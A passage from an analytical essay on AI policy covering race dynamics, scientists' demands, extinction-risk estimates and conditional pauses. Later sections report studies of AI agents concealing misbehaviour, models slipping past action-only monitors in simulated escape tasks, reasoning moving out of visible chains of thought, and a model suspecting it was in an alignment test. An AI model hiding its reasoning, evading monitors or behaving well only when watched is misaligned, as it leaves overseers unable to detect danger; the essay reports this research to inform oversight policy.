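The company does better by matching its rival, since racing yields 80 rather than 65.6 if the rival races, and slowing yields 95 rather than 82 if the rival slows. Both would like to slow down, and each needs only to be confident that the other will. The company should slow once it thinks the chance of its rival slowing is above about 53%. Inspectors who can verify what each company is doing would help create that confidence.

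Now suppose that being the sole leader is worth 120 instead of 100. Racing against a rival that slows is then worth 82% × 120 = 98.4, more than the 95 from slowing too. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get 80 each, although both would get 95 if they slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the companies' position. Trust no longer helps, because a company that is certain its rival will slow still does better by racing, so somebody has to enforce the deal.

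The switch happens when sole leadership is worth about 116. Nobody can measure that value, but Axios reports that a third of US wealth depends on AI-related shares, so it would be optimistic to assume that no company values the lead that highly. If leadership were worth 120, though, a fine equal to only 3.4 points on this scale would be enough to keep each company from breaking a deal that the other was keeping.

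Fear of extinction can deter companies from racing, as a fine would. If the risk with one company racing were 21% instead of 18%, racing against a rival that slowed would be worth 94.8, just under the 95 from slowing too. The companies would be back in the first version, where trust is enough. Executives who give high risk estimates in public but still say they need enforcement must either value the lead very highly or expect that their rivals do.

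Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote under the July statement that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at every company see that the others also want to slow down. He is right in the first version. In the second, the companies could all know this and still race, so the tools requested in the statement would have to include penalties as well as inspections. *Coordinated Pausing*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how developers could all pause when one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Any such arrangement also has to specify what happens to a company that doesn't pause.

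The example assumes a company cares about its own position. A company that cared only about preventing extinction would slow down even if its rival raced, because that would lower the risk from 20% to 18%. It would have reason to keep racing only if it thought falling behind would raise the risk, for instance by letting a less careful rival lead.

### Competition is a reason for stricter laws

A company racing to build AI has good reason not to stop alone. But that doesn't justify a scientist asking a legislature for a weak law, because a law binds every competitor in its territory at once. If companies race because nobody makes them all stop, the obvious remedy is a rule that does. A disclosure law helps outsiders see what companies are doing but barely changes each company's choices.

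Foreign competition is a better excuse for modest demands. Soares quotes a 2025 interview in which Vance said he didn't know whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, partly because China might not pause too. In early October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). While that was his position, an American scientist could reasonably think a verified treaty was unattainable. The scientist could still have asked for domestic licensing, which slows companies less than a pause and leaves the government free to take China's progress into account.

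### Does a strict demand damage a scientist's credibility?

In 2017 the communication researcher John Kotcher and colleagues published a randomized experiment in *Environmental Communication* that tested whether advocacy affects a climate scientist's credibility. They showed each American participant one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. Participants rated his credibility about equally high for five of the six statements, including a call for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated it lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the statements changed participants' trust in climate scientists as a group.

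The result suggests that advocacy doesn't always damage a scientist's standing, but that the choice of policy matters. Calling for a ban on superintelligence could leave that standing intact, as calling for carbon limits did, or hurt it, as calling for nuclear plants did. The polls in which about two-thirds of Americans supported a pause or a ban make the first outcome more likely among the public. Legislators and their advisers, whom Kotcher's team didn't test, may react differently.

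Strict demands might even help modest ones by making them look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. A commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post credited them with providing such a flank. In 2022, the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested the idea on the animal rights and climate movements. A radical group increased support for a moderate one in the same movement when it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone didn't have this effect.

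Scientists who sign a call for prohibition have a radical agenda but use very mild tactics. On this evidence, they shouldn't expect MIRI's treaty to make a disclosure law look more moderate, but they also have no strong reason to fear that signing will defeat such a law. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all endorsed much stricter rules than SB 1047 by the summer of 2024, and the legislature still passed the bill.

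### Did demands rise when more became possible?

If feasibility explains modest demands, near-term demands should weaken when political support for regulation falls and strengthen when it recovers, while preferred policies stay much the same. The table compares the political situation with what Hinton, Bengio and Russell were asking for at each point.

| Year | Political situation | Near-term demands |
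| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The Senate holds hearings on AI, and OpenAI itself advocates licensing | Russell: a regulator that can withdraw models; Bengio: limits on access and new agencies |
| 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, and Newsom vetoes it | All three: SB 1047 |
| 2025 | The veto stands, and the federal government opposes AI regulation | All three: SB 813, then SB 53 |
| 2026 | AI agents attack other companies, and company chiefs ask for outside control | Hinton: approval before release |

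Political feasibility would explain why the three scientists' near-term demands became weaker between 2023 and 2025, even though Hinton's estimate of the risk went up. The veto is the best test of this explanation because it changed what could pass but gave no new information about how dangerous AI is. Their preferred policy didn't weaken after the veto. All three called for a prohibition in October 2025, when a ban had almost no chance of becoming law.

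The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. Axios traces the change of mood to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's June call for a way to pause, and Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Mythos model had found and learned to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. These events made strict rules more popular, but they also gave scientists new reasons to want them. Hinton might have called in October for approval before release even if the political mood had not changed.

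The White House offered something much milder. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It also vaguely mentions possible future laws. The accord falls short of even the lowest of the five steps of strictness, a transparency law, because it is only a promise. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

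Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Feasibility is a plausible explanation in his case, since he had called for pacing earlier that month and had little chance of getting it from Trump. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Critics of modest demands have a point here, because Amodei's signature also let Sacks treat the matter as settled.

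Others didn't lower their demands to what seemed politically feasible. In the month after the accord was signed, Hinton called for approval before release, which the accord does not require. Within two weeks of the signing, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that Team Human had launched as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

In 2023, Christiano thought a global pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. By September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had given the public some evidence of serious risk. By his own reasoning, the case for asking only for a second-best policy had become much weaker. He joined OpenAI's board that month and isn't known to have called for a pause.

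## Does uncertainty about the risk justify weaker rules?

Some critics doubt that strict rules are politically feasible. They also argue that governments shouldn't restrict AI based on numerical estimates of extinction risk, because nobody can produce a useful one.

### The case against the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made this case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for evidence before worrying. They think people should ask for evidence for extinction estimates too, and they find that no past record, tested theory or forecasting skill supports those estimates.

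Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have compared human extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

Asteroids have never caused human extinction either, but scientists have a theory for estimating the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones happen. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Russell wants AI to be no more dangerous than asteroids and other background risks, but nobody can calculate the risk from AI.

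That leaves personal judgement, such as Hinton's "wild guess". In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of general forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
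| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the forecasters changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

They argue that a government can't decide whom to trust from forecasters' records on other questions, because a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. This overstates the problem, because someone could check only the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. In this example, those events would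 happen about half as often as forecast, which a few thousand cases should reveal. But a good record on elections would still be little evidence that someone can forecast extinction by AI.

They also suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to the safety community. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't tell us whether the estimates are too high or too low. Wishful thinking can also lower estimates, as Bengio says it once lowered his.

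Their political argument is harder to answer. A government that forbids a company to release a model owes an explanation to the people who lose by it, and a scientist's gut feeling is a weak one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold made a similar complaint about Hubinger's estimate. Most people who hear "10%" from a senior Anthropic researcher assume it is an expert finding, he wrote, though no field has a record of predicting such an event. Officials can misread the figures too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

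### What the critics would do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked whether the policies should help if the risk is high. A disclosure law imposes a small enough burden to make sense if the risk is negligible, but it would probably do little to reduce a 10% risk.

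Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), published on 14 September, less than a week after Hubinger gave his estimate. The essay is mainly about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) presents it as a response to Hubinger but notes that it doesn't address his 10% figure directly. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to invest more in control, meaning safeguards such as isolation and monitoring that limit what a model can do even if its goals are bad. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

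SB 53, the California law that Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported, creates no such liability, so on this point two critics who don't trust extinction estimates ask for more than the law does. Doubt about those estimates doesn't have to lead to weaker rules, because many rules have other justifications. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was a good enough reason to regulate the testing of agents, whatever anyone thinks of the extinction risk.

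### Ignorance is not evidence of safety

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the common mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press and that society should "take the plunge" with AI.

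If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, Alexander argues, few people would take comfort in having no record of what such ships do. He also shows how easily people can pick a convenient comparison. He counts about a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species arose and wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that neither comparison establishes how large the risk is.

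They don't commit the fallacy, since they never say that AI will be fine. Alexander's argument shows that ignorance can't justify a probability of extinction near zero, but ignorance can't justify his own 33% either. In a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says Alexander's published figures range from one in five to one in three. Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But then a person who knew nothing would have to give 50% to extinction by AI and also 50% to extinction by AI before 2040, which makes sense only if AI couldn't cause extinction later.

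Reassuring predictions can be wrong too. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. By September 2026, they had admitted that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think most of their framework has held up.

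### A wide range can have the same average

Say the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The expected risk is

50% × 1% + 50% × 19% = 10%.

A government that is unsure of the risk, but whose average estimate is 10%, should expect as many deaths as if it knew the risk was exactly 10%. If it has to decide now, with no chance to learn more, it has just as much reason to act.

A wide range of possible risks can even raise the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 2.8%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the highest figure. The median is 0.55%. Two scientists with identical beliefs could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of five, because one reports the average and the other the median. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

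But the average depends on how much weight the highest estimate is given. If the 10% estimate gets a weight of one in 20 instead of one in four, and the other three share the rest equally, the average falls to about 0.9%. Nobody has good evidence for either weight, so the doubts about individual estimates apply to the average too.

A government that refuses to put a number on the extinction risk still acts on an implicit estimate. Suppose a halt would remove the danger but do harm as bad as a 5% risk of extinction. A government that never intends to halt is then acting as though the risk is below 5%, without having to defend that estimate. A government that plans to halt once it knows more has a much better argument for not halting now.

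### When learning first is right

Suppose again that the risk of extinction is either 1% or 19%. Stopping removes that risk, but losing the benefits of AI is as bad as a 5% risk of extinction. The table measures all harms in points, each as bad as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction.

| Choice | Cost if the risk is 1% | Cost if the risk is 19% | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go on | 1 | 19 | 10 |
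| Stop now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learn first, and the answer comes in time | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Learn first, and the answer comes too late | 1 | 19 | 10 |

Stopping now is twice as good as continuing, but first learning how large the risk is would be even better if the answer comes in time, because it avoids an unnecessary halt in half of all cases. If everyone knew the risk was exactly 10%, there would be nothing to learn and no reason to wait. So uncertainty can justify a milder rule at first, but only because someone may be able to reduce that uncertainty.

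Now let *q* be the chance that the answer comes too late. The average cost of learning first is

3 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q* = 3 + 7*q*.

This exceeds 5, the cost of stopping now, once *q* is above two-sevenths, or about 29%.

Much of the dispute between people who want transparency first and people who want a halt now is about *q*. Defenders of disclosure laws expect these laws to reveal danger while there is still time to respond. MIRI doubts that anyone can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Two scientists could agree on the 10% estimate, the uncertainty around it and the downsides of a halt, and still want opposite policies because one puts *q* at 10% and the other at 50%.

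If stopping loses *c* points, stopping now is better than learning first when *q* is above (*c* − 1) / (19 − *c*).

| Cost of stopping | Stop now if the chance of learning too late is above |
| --- | --- |
| 2 points | 6% |
| 5 points | 29% |
| 8 points | 64% |
| 10 points or more | Never |

Someone who expects great benefits from AI will therefore accept a much higher chance of a late warning.

An answer is also useless if nobody acts on it. In the made-up example of a disclosure law, a danger sign led to effective action only 5% of the time. That makes *q* 95% and the loss from learning first 9.65 points, hardly better than going on. With perfect reporting and a regulator able to stop a model, the 5% would rise to 30% and the loss would fall to 7.9 points, but stopping now would still be better. Defenders of starting with transparency need to show that someone will be ready to use what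 it reveals.

The comparison so far treats a halt as permanent. Suppose instead that a short halt loses one point and researchers learn the true risk during it. If the risk is 1%, work resumes and the total loss is 2 points. If it is 19%, the halt continues and the total loss is 5. The average loss is 3.5, so learning while development continues is better only if *q* is below about 7%. Bostrom would object that researchers learn most from the real system once it exists, and that a temporary ban may never end. If he is right about either, a short halt has much less of an advantage.

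### Who chooses the danger signs?

A conditional pause is a plan to learn first, with the decision to stop made in advance. It also avoids part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a rule such as "pause if a model can copy itself to other computers" doesn't require a probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of such milestones can be useful, but they warn that the details of how a milestone is defined matter. On the forecasting site Metaculus, over 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question was actually about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A badly defined danger sign could likewise appear in a harmless model or be absent from a dangerous one.

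For a conditional pause, *q* is the chance that a real danger produces no sign in time. By the earlier calculation, the signs must catch at least 71% of real dangers to make the rule better than stopping now. They can also go off needlessly. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm when the risk is only 1%, and the false alarm leads to a full halt, the average cost is

3 + 7*q* + 2*f*.

Missing a real danger is three and a half times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule should use signs that miss few real dangers, even if they give more false alarms. For example, using a sign that misses 10% of real dangers and gives false alarms half the time loses 4.7 points, slightly less than stopping now, while using one that misses 40% and gives false alarms only 5% of the time loses 5.9.

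A company has good reason to prefer the second sign. It bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales, while everyone on Earth shares the harm from a miss. Companies that have promised to pause still judge their own danger signs, and they can drop a commitment, as Anthropic has done. An outside body that chose and measured the signs would have less reason to make them too hard to trigger, though it would depend on companies for much of its information.

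### Would the signs appear in time?

Recent incidents give some reason for optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the behaviour of rogue agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, agrees that today's systems are fairly bad at concealment, as the incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning, but he warns that this may not last.

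Rein links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Getting five rival companies to stop would take far longer than it took one company to stop its own run, so the warning sign would have to appear much earlier.

Many of these warnings come from a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In July 2025, Bengio and others argued that people could watch this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but this opportunity might be fragile (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote there, which would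 make it hard for them to hide a plan.

Since then the evidence has mostly gone the other way. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped write the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes. In November he and his colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that models with better basic training can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, and that some later training can give them more control over what they do write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

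The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported similar results on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when models were told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of one Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment test. If it behaved well for that reason, the test would show no sign of danger.

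These findings make a late warning more likely, but we can't tell from them how likely. OpenAI's researchers call their two measures imperfect, and a model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so. Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its answer. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. Nobody yet knows whether this would work as well on the largest models, or whether companies would use it if it made their products worse.

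If monitoring keeps getting weaker, a danger sign that works today may fail in two years, and *q* rises while governments wait. A conditional pause could allow for this by treating the loss of monitoring as another danger sign. Companies would then have to stop when evaluators could no longer tell what a model was doing, even without proof of harm. The institute's evidence suggests that a strict version of that rule might take effect quite soon. Pachocki himself called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

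### The report Bengio chairs

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, backed by some 30 governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Early measures might prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The experts didn't say which mistake would be worse, because the report makes no policy recommendations.

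It gives no extinction probability of its own either. The first edition said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. An official who read nothing else by Bengio would not learn about his 20% estimate or that he wants to prohibit superintelligence.

The restriction comes with chairing the report. Governments that disagree about AI regulation would probably not support a joint report that recommended specific laws, and the UN's climate panel works under a similar rule. The lack of recommendations is therefore not evidence that Bengio wants weak rules. He signed the call for a prohibition while chairing the report, so the role hasn't stopped him from making strict demands under his own name.

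His team does some of the work of learning first by telling governments what researchers have found. A yearly review is slow for this. Between March and December 2026, the evidence on whether people could monitor a model's reasoning went from reassuring to worrying. The team had already begun publishing shorter updates in autumn 2025, but it can't make any government act on them.
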